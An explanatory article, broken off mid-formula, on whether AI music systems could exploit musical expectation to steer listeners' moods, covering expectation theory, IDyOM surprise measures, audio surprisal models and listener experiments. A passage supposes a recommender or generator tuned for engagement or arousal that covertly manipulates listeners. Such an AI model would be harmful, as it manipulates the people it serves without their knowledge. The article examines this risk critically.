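# Can AI use musical expectation and surprise to manipulate listeners' moods?

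## What is musical expectation, and why might a machine exploit it?

Musical expectation is a listener's mostly unconscious prediction of what will come next in the music. It may be about a single note or chord, or something larger, such as when the drums will come back in. Many psychologists and music theorists attribute part of music's emotional force to how a piece fulfills or defies these predictions, and computers can now estimate how predictable each moment of a piece is. The worry is that software that composes music or chooses the next track might use these estimates to influence people's feelings, or to keep them listening, without their knowledge.

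The textbook example is the cadence, a chord progression that closes a phrase as a full stop closes a sentence. In the key of C major, the usual ending goes from a G major chord to a C major chord, written V–I because G is the fifth note of the scale and C the first. A composer can prepare this ending and then play an A minor chord (vi) instead of the C major. The A minor chord shares two of its three notes with C major and isn't harsh in itself, so it startles only because of where it comes. Rohrmeier (2013), in *Musical Expectancy*, cites a study of J. S. Bach's chorales, which are hymn tunes set for several voices, in which V–I is roughly seven times as likely as V–vi. The likelihood of V–I is calculated by counting the V–I pairs in the collection and dividing by the number of V chords.

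Researchers compute two quantities from probabilities like these. Surprise, or information content, measures how improbable an event was given what came before, and equals the negative logarithm of the event's probability. With logarithms to base 2, a chord that is one-seventh as likely as another carries about 2.8 bits more surprise. Uncertainty, or entropy, measures how spread out the predictions were before the event, and equals the average surprise over all the possible next events. The diverted cadence combines low uncertainty with high surprise because the listener was fairly sure that a different chord would follow.

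Composers also play with timing, sometimes by delaying an expected event rather than replacing it with a different one. *The role of expectation in music* (2023) gives an example from the last movement of Tchaikovsky's Fourth Symphony, where melody, rhythm and harmony all lead listeners to expect the full orchestra at a particular moment. Instead, the violins play a further line for some seconds before the full orchestra enters.

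Musical expectation arises in listening rather than in the score, as Rohrmeier insists, and it varies with what the listener has heard before. In eighteenth-century music a major chord with an added sixth normally leads to another chord, whereas Debussy and Duke Ellington could use it as a point of rest. Pearce (2018), in *Statistical learning and probabilistic prediction in music cognition*, reviews evidence that people learn such regularities through mere exposure. American adults notice changes to a rhythm more easily in metres with evenly spaced beats than in uneven ones such as 7/8, while adults from Turkey and the Balkans, where uneven metres are common, do equally well with both. American infants show no such bias at six months but do at twelve. Two weeks of listening to Balkan music removed the bias in twelve-month-olds but not in American adults. Predicting a listener's surprise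 therefore requires some knowledge of what that listener has heard, and a company that logs what each customer plays already has part of it.

### Meyer, Huron and the feelings that predictions produce

The American music theorist Leonard Meyer built the first influential theory of how musical expectation produces emotion in *Emotion and Meaning in Music* (1956). His central claim was that emotion arises when "a tendency to respond is arrested or inhibited". The music psychologist Huron quotes and analyses this claim in *Leonard Meyer*, a set of teaching notes on the book. A V chord, for example, sets up a tendency towards the I chord. If the I chord arrives late or not at all, the blocked tendency turns into feeling. Meyer treated delay and suspense as the same thing on different scales, because even a short delay makes the listener aware that the music could go more than one way.

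Meyer thought that the response to an unexpected event in music depends on the listener. People may suspend judgement and trust that the event will make sense later, or they may hear it as a deliberate blunder, as in comic music. If it never makes sense, they may also reject the whole thing with irritation. Meyer also thought that no emotion is pleasant or unpleasant in itself. Falling through the air terrifies a person who has no idea of the outcome, but the same fall on an amusement-park parachute can be a delight because the rider believes it will end well.

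Meyer's theory has gaps. Huron objects that Meyer conflated expectation, emotion and meaning, which has the odd consequence that music in a wholly unfamiliar style must be meaningless. He adds that single sounds can affect a listener's feelings by seeming "cute" or "nervous". Egermann (2013), in *Zum Zusammenhang von musikalischer Erwartung und Emotion*, points out that Meyer's mechanism covers only expectations that fail, so it does not explain the satisfaction people take in a cadence that resolves as they expected.

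Fifty years after Meyer, Huron proposed in *Sweet anticipation* that expectation produces feeling through five separate response systems, whose initials give the theory its name, ITPRA. Aiello, in *David Huron, Sweet Anticipation* (2007), describes the book as an attempt to revisit Meyer's topic with later findings. According to the theory, animals that foresee events survive better, so good feelings evolved to reward accurate prediction and bad feelings to punish mistakes.

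Two of the five responses begin before the awaited event. The imagination response is the feeling that comes from picturing a future outcome, and it motivates people to seek or avoid that outcome. The tension response is a rise in alertness and bodily arousal as the event approaches, and it grows when the timing is uncertain, as in the Tchaikovsky passage. The other three follow the event. The prediction response is a small pleasure at having guessed right or displeasure at having guessed wrong, whatever the event itself is like. The reaction response is a fast reflex that defends against the worst case. It starts less than 150 milliseconds after the event begins, according to Schwab-Felisch (2013), in *David Huron, Sweet Anticipation*. The appraisal response is a slower, conscious judgement of what has happened, which can confirm or overrule the reflex.

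This arrangement lets Huron explain why people enjoy surprises, which is puzzling if wrong predictions feel bad. When an A minor chord replaces the expected C major, the prediction and reaction responses are both negative. A moment later, in the appraisal response, the listener recognizes that there is no danger, and the relief feels stronger by contrast with the negative responses before it. Huron calls this contrastive valence. It resembles Meyer's example of the parachute ride, but Huron adds a sequence of events. Huron also matches three strong responses to music with three ancient reactions to threat: shivers with fighting, laughter with fleeing, and awe with freezing.

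People spend over 99 per cent of their listening time on music they have already heard, according to Huron, as reported by Schwab-Felisch. He argues that a chord can still surprise someone who knows it is coming because people hold several kinds of expectation at once. Schematic expectations come from a whole style, veridical ones from memory of a particular piece, dynamic ones from patterns within the piece as it unfolds, and conscious ones from sources such as a concert programme. A chord can therefore match the listener's memory of the song but still be unusual for the style, and the fast reflex responds to it afresh each time. If Huron is right, a machine would not need an endless supply of new music to work on people's expectations.

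Only part of this is established. Egermann noted in 2013 that experiments had concentrated on broken expectations, that nobody had properly tested the fine distinctions between prediction, reaction and appraisal, and that Huron gives no musical example of the imagination response. Meyer's and Huron's theories are best read as a source of hypotheses. Meyer's student Eugene Narmour made some of these hypotheses precise with rules for melody, and later researchers did so with statistical models that learn probabilities from large collections of music.

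### Words for feelings and for machines

Researchers who test such hypotheses usually describe emotion with two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). Terror and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. *How Familiarity, Musical Affinity, and ADHD Shape Adolescents' Perception of Musical Emotions* explains that many researchers prefer these scales to a list of emotions such as happiness, sadness and anger because musical feelings often fit no single label and sad music can be a pleasure to hear.

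Felt emotion is what the listener feels, while perceived emotion is what the listener thinks the music expresses. A person can recognise a funeral march as mournful and still feel cheerful. *Beyond the words*, a study of how readers judge poems, draws on music research to warn that the two may differ. Meyer suspected in 1956 that people who report an emotion may be naming the one they believe the passage is supposed to indicate. This distinction limits what an experiment can show. Software that correctly labels songs as sad has captured perceived emotion, which is not evidence that it can make anyone sad.

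Chills are goosebumps or shivers that accompany intense pleasure in music. They interest researchers because they are a physical sign of emotion and seem to be linked to expectation. *Misophonia reactions in the general population are correlated with strong emotional reactions* reports that as many as 90 per cent of listeners say they sometimes have chills, and most connect them with surprising moments, such as when a new voice enters, the harmony or loudness changes unexpectedly, or something comes earlier or later than expected. These self-reports do not show that surprise alone is enough to cause chills. *A chill brain-music interface for enhancing music chills with personalized playlists* summarises brain-imaging work in which chills accompanied activity in regions that also respond to food, sex and drugs. The paper combines a brain interface with personalised playlists to enhance chills.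 A system that measures a listener's reaction and uses it to choose or alter what plays next is called a closed loop.

A generator is an AI system that composes or synthesises music, and a recommender is one that chooses which existing tracks a listener hears next. Engagement means measured use, such as minutes played, tracks finished or skipped, and return visits. An objective is the quantity a system is trained or tuned to increase.

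A machine could come to exploit musical expectation even if its objective doesn't include emotion. Suppose a recommender's objective is minutes played, and songs with a certain pattern of surprise keep people from pressing skip. The recommender could then come to favour those songs without any engineer intending it or writing code that refers to surprise. A company could also exploit expectation deliberately, by making arousal itself the objective and tuning a generator to raise or lower it. Both are possible in principle, but that doesn't show that either occurs.

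### What covert tuning would require

For musical expectation to become a means of steering people without their knowledge, five things would have to be true together:

1. Software can measure how surprising a musical event is.
2. The measurement predicts what listeners feel.
3. A generator can produce music, or a recommender can select it, according to that measurement.
4. Doing so changes people's mood, or the time they spend listening, in ordinary life.
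5. The listeners do not know that it is happening.

Each of these links is a separate factual question, and good evidence for one does little to establish the next. The first two are the most thoroughly studied. Pearce reviews experiments in which computed surprise closely matched listeners' own expectations, and others in which passages with high surprise went with higher arousal and lower valence. The valence finding is in tension with Huron's theory, which holds that surprise can be pleasurable, so even the direction of the effect should be stated with caution. Pearce also stresses that expectation is only one of several ways music moves people. Memories or loudness may outweigh it in a given song.

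The third link is an engineering one, and it does not follow from the second. A measure that describes existing music well may be a poor guide for writing new music. Composers whose surprises work have usually attended to much else too, and a program that aims for the right level of surprise may achieve it and still produce dull music.

The theories are less helpful at the fourth link. Meyer separated emotion, which he called "temporary and evanescent", from mood, which is comparatively stable, and set out to explain emotion. A diverted cadence produces a brief feeling. Whether thousands of these feelings, spread over weeks of headphone listening, change someone's mood is an empirical question that neither Meyer's theory nor Huron's settles. Changes in listening time also may not match changes in mood. A playlist might hold someone's attention for an extra hour without making them feel better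 or worse, or it might calm them so well that they turn the music off.

The fifth link concerns what the listener knows, which depends largely on the setting. Someone who plays a sleep playlist has chosen it for its effect. A volunteer connected to a brain interface is almost certainly aware of the equipment. The influence is covert when a listener asks for nothing in particular and a system adjusts the music towards an undisclosed goal. Whether that would count as manipulation depends on the definition, which can wait until the facts are clearer.

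The links also require different kinds of evidence. Laboratory and concert-hall experiments can test the first two, and working systems can demonstrate the third. The fourth requires studies of people in everyday life, and the fifth requires records of what companies do and what they tell their users. A successful experiment does not show that any company uses the technique, nor does a patent or job advertisement show that it works. Because the question is about music, findings from other media, such as video or social feeds, are relevant only where nobody has yet done the equivalent work with music.

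## How does a computer measure surprise in music?

A program measures how surprising a note or chord is by assigning a probability to everything that could have come at that point, then looking up the probability of what did come. Obtaining these probabilities is most of the work, and methods differ mainly in how they do it. Researchers have used hand-written rules, counts from collections of scores and, more recently, neural networks trained on recordings.

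### From Narmour's rules to learning from a corpus

Eugene Narmour's implication-realization model, published in 1990, uses rules about intervals, the distances in pitch between successive notes. A small interval implies another small one in the same direction, while a large interval implies a smaller one in the opposite direction. Given two notes, a program can use such rules to score how well each possible third note fits. The rules stay the same whatever music a person has heard, though Narmour thought that listeners also have top-down expectations, which they learn from experience (Lizé Masclef and Keller, 2023, *Deep Generative Models of Music Expectation*).

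Pearce sees some merit in rule-based models because an analyst can check exactly which rule a note has broken. But these models depend heavily on the expertise of whoever wrote the rules, and they can't explain how listeners learn a style. A program with fixed rules has to treat American and Turkish adults as the same listener, although the two groups hear uneven rhythms differently.

Meyer had already pointed to an alternative in 1957, when he wrote that "musical styles are internalized probability systems" (quoted in Hansen and Pearce, 2014, *Predictive uncertainty in auditory sequence processing*). If he was right, a program could learn a style by counting what follows what in a large collection of music, or corpus. In *MEX*, Bjare, Kim and colleagues (2026) trace the change of approach partly to work by Tillmann and colleagues in 2000, in which a neural network learned about Western keys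 just from exposure to tone sequences.

Programs that learn from a corpus often predict listeners' expectations about pitch more accurately than rule-based programs do, according to Pearce. But when researchers asked 25 people to mark where the phrases ended in 15 pop and folk songs, rule-based programs mostly matched the answers better than the corpus-based one did. The comparison is a little unfair because designers had tuned the rule-based programs for that task.

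### Surprise and uncertainty in bits

Once a model has supplied the probabilities, two formulas from Claude Shannon's information theory give the surprise and the uncertainty:

surprise of event *e* = −log₂ *p*(*e* | context)

uncertainty = −Σ *p*(*x* | context) × log₂ *p*(*x* | context), summed over every possible next event *x*

The vertical bar means "given", so *p*(*e* | context) is the probability of the event given the music before it. Suppose that after the chords C, F and G a model allows four possible next chords, with these probabilities:

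| Next chord | Probability | Surprise (bits) | Probability × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.360 |
| A minor | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.464 |
| F | 0.08 | 3.64 | 0.292 |
| A flat | 0.02 | 5.64 | 0.113 |

A chord with one more bit of surprise is half as probable. The last column adds up to 1.23 bits, which is the uncertainty before the next chord arrives. With four options, the maximum uncertainty is 2 bits, when each chord has a probability of 0.25. The uncertainty here is about 61 per cent of that maximum, and this ratio lets us compare situations with different numbers of options.

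Surprise alone doesn't measure how strongly the music pointed to a different chord. In the table, A minor carries 2.32 bits of surprise, and the model gives C a much higher probability than the other chords. If all four chords were equally likely, A minor would still carry 2 bits, even though nothing in the music would have pointed to a different chord.

Researchers have tested models' estimates of surprise against human listeners far more often than their estimates of uncertainty. Hansen and Pearce tested uncertainty with 17 musicians and 17 non-musicians. They used a model to pick 24 melody openings, half with very uncertain continuations and half with fairly certain ones, and asked people how sure they felt about what would come next. The correlation between these answers and entropy, the model's measure of uncertainty, was 0.20, which was not significant. The listeners then heard each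 opening with nine different continuations and rated how unexpected each one was. The evenness of the spread of these ratings did correlate with the model's entropy, at 0.47. People's uncertainty therefore showed better in their reactions to actual notes than in their own reports, which is moderate support for the model's measure from a small set of melodies.

### How IDyOM arrives at its probabilities

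Most of this research uses IDyOM, a program Pearce introduced in a doctoral thesis in 2005. *GraphIDyOM* (Bono Rosselló, 2026) describes in detail how it works. IDyOM first turns each note into one or more symbols, which may stand for its pitch, duration, place in the scale or interval from the previous note. It can convert predictions about one property into predictions about another. For instance, if the current note is middle C, the probability of "up two semitones" becomes a probability for D.

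The computer then counts how often each chord follows a given sequence, as with the V–I pairs in Bach's chorales, though the sequences can be longer. If C–F–G occurs 100 times in the corpus and a C chord follows it 70 times, the probability of C after that sequence is 0.70.

Deciding how far back to look is difficult. A long context is specific, but it may have occurred only once in the corpus. The count would then give a probability of 1 to whatever followed it and 0, which means infinite surprise, to everything else. Short contexts occur often enough for reliable counts but leave out most of what the listener has just heard.

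IDyOM combines the two using prediction by partial matching, a technique from data compression. It starts with the longest context for which it has counts and reserves some probability for continuations that never followed that context. It distributes the reserved probability using the next shorter context, again reserving some, and repeats this down to a context of no notes. It divides what remains equally among all possible events, so no event has a probability of zero.

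The program runs this procedure twice, with different counts. The long-term model uses counts from a corpus, which stands in for a lifetime of listening, and these counts stay fixed while a piece plays. The short-term model starts empty with each new piece and updates its counts after every event, so it picks up patterns specific to that piece.

A weighted geometric mean then combines the two sets of probabilities. For each possible event, the program raises the long-term and short-term probabilities to powers that add up to one, multiplies them, and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, the chord probabilities in the table could come from the long-term model. If this song has kept moving from G to A minor, the short-term model might give A minor 0.70, C 0.20, and F and A flat 0.05 each. With equal weights, C and A minor both end up at about 0.44, and the surprise of A minor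 falls from 2.32 bits to 1.17.

In practice, a model gets more weight when its probabilities are concentrated on a few events. Early in a song, the short-term model has little data, so its probabilities are nearly flat. With the settings Bono Rosselló used for testing, a completely flat short-term model would get only about 3 per cent of the weight when combined with the long-term model in the table.

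Pearce gives an example from Schubert's Octet, using a version of IDyOM trained on 903 folk songs and chorales. Meyer had analysed the same melody by hand and remarked that at one point it goes to the G he expected but "in the wrong register", an octave too low. IDyOM gave the high G a probability of 0.186 (2.4 bits of surprise) and the low G that Schubert wrote a probability of 0.015 (6.1 bits). When the theme returns, Schubert replaces the G with a high A (6.3 bits). The high G finally follows, with a probability of 0.535 (0.9 bits). The surprise values rise and fall where Meyer heard tension and release, but this is a single well-chosen melody, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

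IDyOM needs music as symbols rather than sound, and it handles only one sequence at a time, such as a melody or a series of chords. It does not account for timbre or loudness. Pearce expects that styles which depend on those qualities, such as electronic music and soundscapes, involve a kind of prediction that IDyOM does not capture.

Different versions of IDyOM can give different surprise values for the same music. The original is written in the programming language Lisp, and others have rewritten it in Python. Bono Rosselló compared two Python versions with the original on 185 melodies from Bach chorales. His own version, GraphIDyOM, matched the original almost exactly, with correlations of at least 0.9997. IDyOMpy, an earlier version that lacks some of the original's settings, reached only 0.61 to 0.72 in the configurations it could run, and its surprise values for pitch differed by 1.4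 bits on average. A claim about "IDyOM surprise" is therefore hard to check without knowing which software and settings were used. GraphIDyOM also takes less than two thousandths of a second per note, fast enough to follow music as it plays.

### Do the scores match what listeners find surprising?

In an early test, Manzara and colleagues gave 15 people virtual money to bet on each successive note of a Bach chorale until they got it right. Listeners who found a note obvious won a lot on it, so their winnings measured how expected each note was. Pearce reports that across this and several other kinds of experiment, the surprise values IDyOM calculated explained up to 83 per cent of the variation in listeners' expectations about pitch. That is the best result, and the tests mostly used single melodies in familiar Western styles, so it should not be taken as typical of music in general.

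Cheung, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive and sensory expectations independently shape musical expectancy and pleasure*, used music closer to what people choose to hear. They took 30 chord progressions from American chart hits of 1958 to 1991 and removed the melodies and words. They then transposed every progression to C major and gave every chord the same length, 2.4 seconds, with a simple rhythm behind it. In their first experiment, 13 musicians and 12 non-musicians moved a slider to rate how surprising they found each of about 1,000 chords. IDyOM calculated the surprise of the same chords after training on the other songs in the collection.

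When IDyOM's surprise score rose by one standard deviation, musicians' ratings rose by 0.53 of a standard deviation and non-musicians' by 0.32. The probabilities that IDyOM learns from a corpus seem to be closer to the expectations of people with years of training, though they also partly reflect everyone else's.

Cheung and colleagues also tested three models that work from the sound of the chords. The most successful, the periodicity pitch model, simulates how nerve cells in the ear respond to a chord and compares the result with a fading trace of the chords before it. A chord that clashes with this trace should surprise even a listener who doesn't know the style. The model's effects were smaller, about 0.2 in both groups, but they hardly changed when the researchers added IDyOM to the analysis, so each model explained some variation in the ratings that the other did not. IDyOM explained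 about three times as much of the variation as the pitch model in musicians' ratings and about twice as much in non-musicians'.

The other two acoustic models did badly. One measured how much the overtones of neighbouring chords overlap, and its scores had no meaningful relation to the ratings. The other combined sound with some information about keys, and among non-musicians its scores correlated slightly with the ratings in the wrong direction. A measure can be based on a sensible idea about surprise and still fail to predict it, so each new one needs to be tested with listeners.

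This is good evidence that a computer can measure something people recognise as surprise. It is weaker evidence that a computer can predict one person's response, because Cheung and colleagues averaged the ratings within each group before comparing them with the models. Averaging hides individual differences and usually makes a model look better. These ratings also don't show whether people enjoyed the surprises, which the researchers examined separately with pleasantness ratings.

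### Better predictions of music can be worse predictions of listeners

IDyOM's counts become sparse when the context is longer than a few notes, whereas neural networks can use much longer contexts. In *Cortical activity during naturalistic music listening reflects short-range predictions*, Kern, Heilbron and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model that predicts music better also estimates human surprise better. They compared IDyOM with a set of simple melodic principles formulated by David Temperley and with the Music Transformer, a neural network that can use hundreds of earlier notes.

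IDyOM's short-term model correctly guessed the next note in 19 pieces 58 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the Music Transformer, 27 per cent for IDyOM's long-term model and 19 per cent for Temperley's principles. The researchers then recorded the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 35 people listening to the same pieces, and tested which model's surprise values best predicted the recordings. The Music Transformer and IDyOM's long-term model did best, with no significant difference between them, and the short-term model did worst. Listeners' brains apparently responded more to how unusual a note was for music in general than to how unusual it was for the piece they were hearing.

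The length of the context also mattered. The Music Transformer kept getting better at predicting the music as its context grew to 350 notes, but its match with the brain recordings was best at nine notes and got worse after that. Kern and colleagues found the same pattern in electrical recordings from 20 other listeners. Such a network can use the return of material from minutes earlier to predict what comes next, even if that return hardly affects the listener's response. A more powerful music model therefore doesn't automatically give a company a better gauge of human surprise, and the company may even have to limit the model's context to get one.

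The gains were also tiny. Predictions based on note onsets and basic properties of the sound already had a correlation of about 0.13 with actual brain activity, and adding the best surprise scores raised it by only 0.004. Brain recordings are very noisy, so even a reliable gain can be small, as this one was. It shows that the brain registers something like computed surprise, but it is far from enough to read a listener's surprise from the brain note by note.

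### Surprise from recorded sound

Haydn's "Surprise" Symphony is named for a sudden loud chord after the quiet opening of its slow movement. IDyOM would not capture most of that surprise because it has no information about loudness. Streaming services also hold recordings rather than the scores IDyOM needs. For both reasons, researchers have tried to compute surprise directly from sound.

Many AI music generators can also measure surprise. They build a piece step by step, calculating at each step how likely the possible continuations are. Given an existing recording, the same models can calculate how likely each moment of it was.

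Bjare, Cantisani and colleagues (2025) did this for popular songs in *Estimating Musical Surprisal in Audio*. They compressed each recording into about 11 frames per second, with 64 numbers in each frame, and trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, on some 17,700 songs to predict the next frame. Surprise is again a negative logarithm, but because the numbers in a frame can take any value, the model assigns the actual next frame a probability density rather than a probability. A density can be greater than one, so surprise can be negative, and its values can't be compared with the bits in the chord example.

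The researchers compared the model's surprise scores with several features of the music in three collections of songs. The scores correlated more strongly with loudness (0.45 to 0.70) and changes in timbre (0.38 to 0.56) than with dissonance (at most 0.21) or rhythmic complexity (at most 0.11). A high score might therefore mean little except that extra instruments had started playing. Loudness and timbre matter to listeners, so this isn't simply an error, but it differs greatly from the harmonic surprise of a diverted cadence. The model slightly improved predictions of brain activity in 20 people who listened to songs, even after the researchers allowed for the energy of the sound.

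Bjare, Lattner and Widmer (2025), in *Estimating Musical Surprisal from Audio in Autoregressive Diffusion Model Noise Spaces*, looked for a way to make surprise estimates depend more on pitch. A diffusion model learns to produce music by removing noise in stages. Adding noise to a recording erases fine details, such as subtle changes of timbre, before coarser features, such as pitch, so a moderately noisy version should mostly retain the notes. They played a C major arpeggio four times and added a C sharp, which lies outside the key, to the last one. The estimated surprise peaked sharply at the wrong note with both a piano and a synthesizer sound, and with added noise the surprise curves for the two instruments looked more alike.

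The effect was much weaker across 49 Irish folk tunes. No direct measurement of pitch surprise exists for recordings, so the researchers used IDyOM's scores as a substitute. Their best diffusion model correlated with IDyOM at 0.14 without noise and 0.26 with noise. The highest correlation for recorded singing was 0.21, perhaps because singers slide between notes and consonants make small bursts of sound.

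Moments to which a model assigns low probability may also be mistakes. Li, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, compared the surprise and uncertainty computed by MusicGen, Meta's music generator, with people's ratings of machine-made music from five collections. A clip's average surprise barely correlated with its rating (−0.08 across all the collections). Changes in surprise over time were far more informative, and a small network trained on these curves predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.64.

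Li and colleagues also identified moments where MusicGen had low uncertainty but the next sound was very improbable. Clips with more of these moments got somewhat lower ratings, while clips with more moments of high uncertainty and high surprise got higher ratings. The first result may not apply to diverted cadences, even though they also surprise a listener who is fairly sure what comes next. The surprise and uncertainty scores are for small slices of sound, not chords, and an improbable slice in machine-made audio may well be a flaw, which this method can't distinguish from a surprise the composer intended.

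### What the MEX benchmark tests

Until recently each group tested its audio model on its own music, which made the results hard to compare. The MEX benchmark of November 2026 offers a common set of four tasks. Bjare and colleagues ran it on two audio models that some of them had helped to develop, one of the earlier type and one diffusion model.

One task checks whether surprise and uncertainty fall when a section of a song returns, as they should if a model adapts to what it has already processed. Both fell in every case, but by at most 0.13 of a standard deviation and often by much less. Another task checks whether sudden changes in surprise coincide with the boundaries between sections, which human annotators had marked in 1,310 recordings. Many boundaries had a peak nearby, but peaks also appeared in many other places. In the earlier diffusion experiments, fewer than one peak in five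 fell within half a second of a boundary.

A third task compares the audio models with IDyOM on 200 Irish folk tunes, played by five synthesised instruments. The correlations were roughly between 0.4 and 0.6. These are well above the 2025 figures, but the tunes and model versions were different, so only part of the rise may reflect real progress. At a correlation of 0.5, one measure accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so findings about IDyOM's surprise can't be assumed to hold for a system that works from sound. The audio models don't need to match IDyOM perfectly, though, because IDyOM ignores loudness and timbre and can hardly be a complete measure of surprise in recordings.

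The remaining task uses electrical brain recordings from people listening to 18 sung melodies. Predictions were better in most cases when they used surprise or uncertainty as well as the loudness of the sound, but the gains were again very small. Three of the eight tests remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, and all three involved the diffusion model with added noise.

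None of the four tasks tests emotion, and none includes listeners' ratings of how surprising the music is. Bjare and colleagues list continuous ratings of surprise and tension among the tasks that future versions could add. A system with no ability to predict anyone's mood could therefore get excellent results on MEX, so a good result shouldn't count as evidence of that ability.

### Why one model's surprise is not every listener's

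A model's surprise scores depend on the music it was trained on. Pearce trained one copy of IDyOM on 769 German folk songs and another on 858 Chinese ones. One German tune had an average surprise of 3.9 bits per note for the German-trained copy and 9.4 for the Chinese-trained copy. One Chinese tune averaged 5.5 bits with Chinese training and 9.3 with German. These were the most extreme cases, but the difference between the two scores was enough to assign 98.5 per cent of all the songs to the right tradition. The study used simulated listeners, and Pearce says that experiments with people still have to confirm the predictions.

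The same flexibility lets researchers model listeners with almost no musical experience. For *Human newborns form musical predictions based on rhythmic but not melodic structure*, researchers trained IDyOM only on the melodies that the babies heard in the experiment, to estimate what they could learn from those melodies alone. The newborns' predictions followed the rhythm and not the melody, so a model that scored both would have predicted melodic surprise that the newborns didn't experience.

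Memory also differs from person to person. Standard IDyOM gives a pattern from the start of its training the same weight as one from a moment ago. A variant by Harrison and colleagues, which GraphIDyOM includes as an option, gives older observations gradually less weight, and this changes the surprise scores for the same piece. It isn't obvious which rate of forgetting would suit a given listener.

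Familiar songs are a further problem because IDyOM empties its short-term model before each piece. Unless someone retrains it, a song gets the same scores on the hundredth hearing as on the first. That may fit Huron's idea that a chord can keep surprising the reflexes of someone who knows it is coming, but it leaves out the listener's memory of the song. The experiments can't show how much this matters, because their designers avoided familiar music. Hansen and Pearce discarded the answers for any melody that a listener recognised, and nobody in Cheung and colleagues' study could name the songs the chords came from. But if Huron's estimate is right, most everyday listening is to music people already know.

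A model of each individual might solve some of these problems. Lizé Masclef and Keller concluded from their experiment that a single model captures differences between people poorly, and they proposed training a separate one for each person. A recommender could then use it to find pleasantly unexpected songs. They left this for future work. A streaming service that tried it would have no record of what the customer had heard on the radio, at concerts or in childhood.

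## How well does measured surprise predict what listeners feel?

A listener can notice that a chord is surprising but feel little, so a program that estimates surprise well may still predict emotion poorly. Researchers have tested this by comparing computed surprise with people's ratings of arousal and pleasantness, and with signals from their bodies and brains. Surprise predicts these responses to some extent, but most of the effects are small. The best-known claim is that people especially enjoy a surprise when they were sure that something else was coming, but the published evidence for it is weaker than the headlines suggested.

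### Arousal at a concert and in the laboratory

Meyer's and Huron's theories both imply that surprising events should raise arousal. Egermann and colleagues tested this in 2013 at a live concert, where 50 people listened to six flute pieces. The researchers used IDyOM to find passages with surprising pitches and compared them with more predictable ones. In the surprising passages, arousal ratings were higher and valence ratings were lower. The listeners' skin also conducted electricity better, a sign of bodily arousal, and their heart rates fell. Their breathing and facial muscles showed no matching change. *Effects of pitch and timing expectancy on musical emotion* (Sauvé, Sayed and colleagues, 2017) describes the influence of expectation here as modest. It adds that a concert leaves a lot uncontrolled, since seeing the performer can also affect the audience's emotions, and that the analysis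 left out surprises in timing.

Sauvé and colleagues tried to remove these complications in the laboratory. They chose 16 Western melodies whose pitches and timing were either predictable or unpredictable according to IDyOM, and played them all with the same piano sound at the same loudness. Twenty people rated how unexpected the music was. Another 20 rated their own arousal and valence by moving a finger around a phone screen, on scales from 0 to 230. The second group's average ratings were:

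| Pitch | Timing | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Predictable | 139 | 172 |
| Unpredictable | Predictable | 121 | 95 |
| Predictable | Unpredictable | 111 | 78 |
| Unpredictable | Unpredictable | 101 | 44 |

Valence fell as the music became less predictable, as the researchers had expected. Arousal also fell, although they had expected it to rise. This is likely because melodies with unpredictable timing also had longer notes, and slower music tends to be less arousing. The paper's discussion swaps the labels of the most and least predictable melodies, so a reader who skips the results could think the prediction about arousal was correct. The averages reported for all the melodies together also don't match those for the separate sets, which makes the exact sizes of the differences doubtful, although the order of the four groups is the same.

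The experiment included an altered version of each melody, in which a program had replaced some of the notes to change how predictable the pitches were. This is a better test of cause and effect than comparing melodies that differ in many ways. In the four most predictable melodies, the replacements raised the average pitch surprise from under 2 bits per note to over 4. Valence fell from 172 to 46, and arousal rose slightly, from 139 to 145. The replacements meant to make unpredictable melodies more predictable instead raised their average surprise. Sauvé and colleagues acknowledge that the program's changes were less smooth than a composer's might have been. Some of the drop in valence could therefore be a reaction to notes that sounded like mistakes.

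A second analysis followed the ratings from moment to moment. Surprises in timing usually had more weight than surprises in pitch, by a factor of 1.1 to 4.3 at similar delays. The analysis could reproduce about 98 per cent of the ratings, but that figure doesn't measure how well surprise predicts emotion, because the analysis also used each person's own ratings from up to three seconds earlier. A listener's finger on the screen usually moves little in a fifth of a second, so the most recent ratings predict the current one well.

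### Liking and the inverted U

In the nineteenth century, Wilhelm Wundt proposed that people take the most pleasure in things of medium complexity. In the 1960s and 1970s, Daniel Berlyne described this as an inverted U, in which liking rises with complexity up to a point and then falls. A song with no surprises would be boring, and one with nothing but surprises would be hard to follow.

Benjamin Gold and colleagues tested this in 2019 with real melodies and IDyOM's scores. Liking followed an inverted U, highest for melodies in the middle of the range, and this pattern persisted when people heard the melodies several times. The effects of surprise and uncertainty also depended on each other. Listeners preferred melodies that were fairly high in one and low in the other. The group explains this by proposing that people enjoy learning, since a surprise informs a listener who felt sure and an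 expected note reassures one who was only guessing.

In *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies* (2023), Gold, Pearce and colleagues repeated their test with 24 people in a brain scanner. The participants heard 50 melodies from several eras and genres, each about 30 seconds long and played one note at a time by a synthesised flute. They moved a joystick to show how much they liked the music, on a scale from −150 to 150.

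This time liking fell as surprise increased, by about 12 points for each standard deviation, rather than following an inverted U. Uncertainty did produce a curve, but the published coefficients put its peak about 1.25 standard deviations below the average, so for most of the melodies more uncertainty also meant less liking. Gold and colleagues note that liking also mostly declined as surprise increased in their 2019 study. They suggest that too few real melodies are simple enough to reveal the rising half of the curve, and that scanner noise may have made people less tolerant of surprise.

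The interaction appeared again, but more weakly than the paper's abstract implies. According to the abstract, people most liked melodies with high uncertainty and low surprise, or with low uncertainty and high surprise. In the results, the second favourite is low uncertainty with *intermediate* surprise, and liking dropped for the most surprising melodies even when uncertainty was low. When the researchers sorted the melodies into four groups, three got similar ratings, and the group that was both uncertain and surprising was rated much lower.

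Surprise alone explained about a tenth of the variation in liking, according to a rough calculation from the published estimates. The statistical model with surprise as its predictor explained 46 per cent, but it also gave each listener a separate baseline, and these baselines differed by more than surprise typically changed the ratings.

### Working through the numbers for pop chords

Cheung and colleagues provide figures that make the interaction easier to see. Besides collecting ratings of surprise, they analysed how pleasant 39 people found the chords in the same 30 pop progressions. They again averaged the ratings for each chord, and then estimated how pleasantness varied with IDyOM's surprise and uncertainty, while allowing for the sound of each chord and for how listeners felt about the progression as a whole. The result amounts to this formula:

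pleasantness = −0.314 × surprise − 0.137 × uncertainty − 0.104 × surprise × uncertainty

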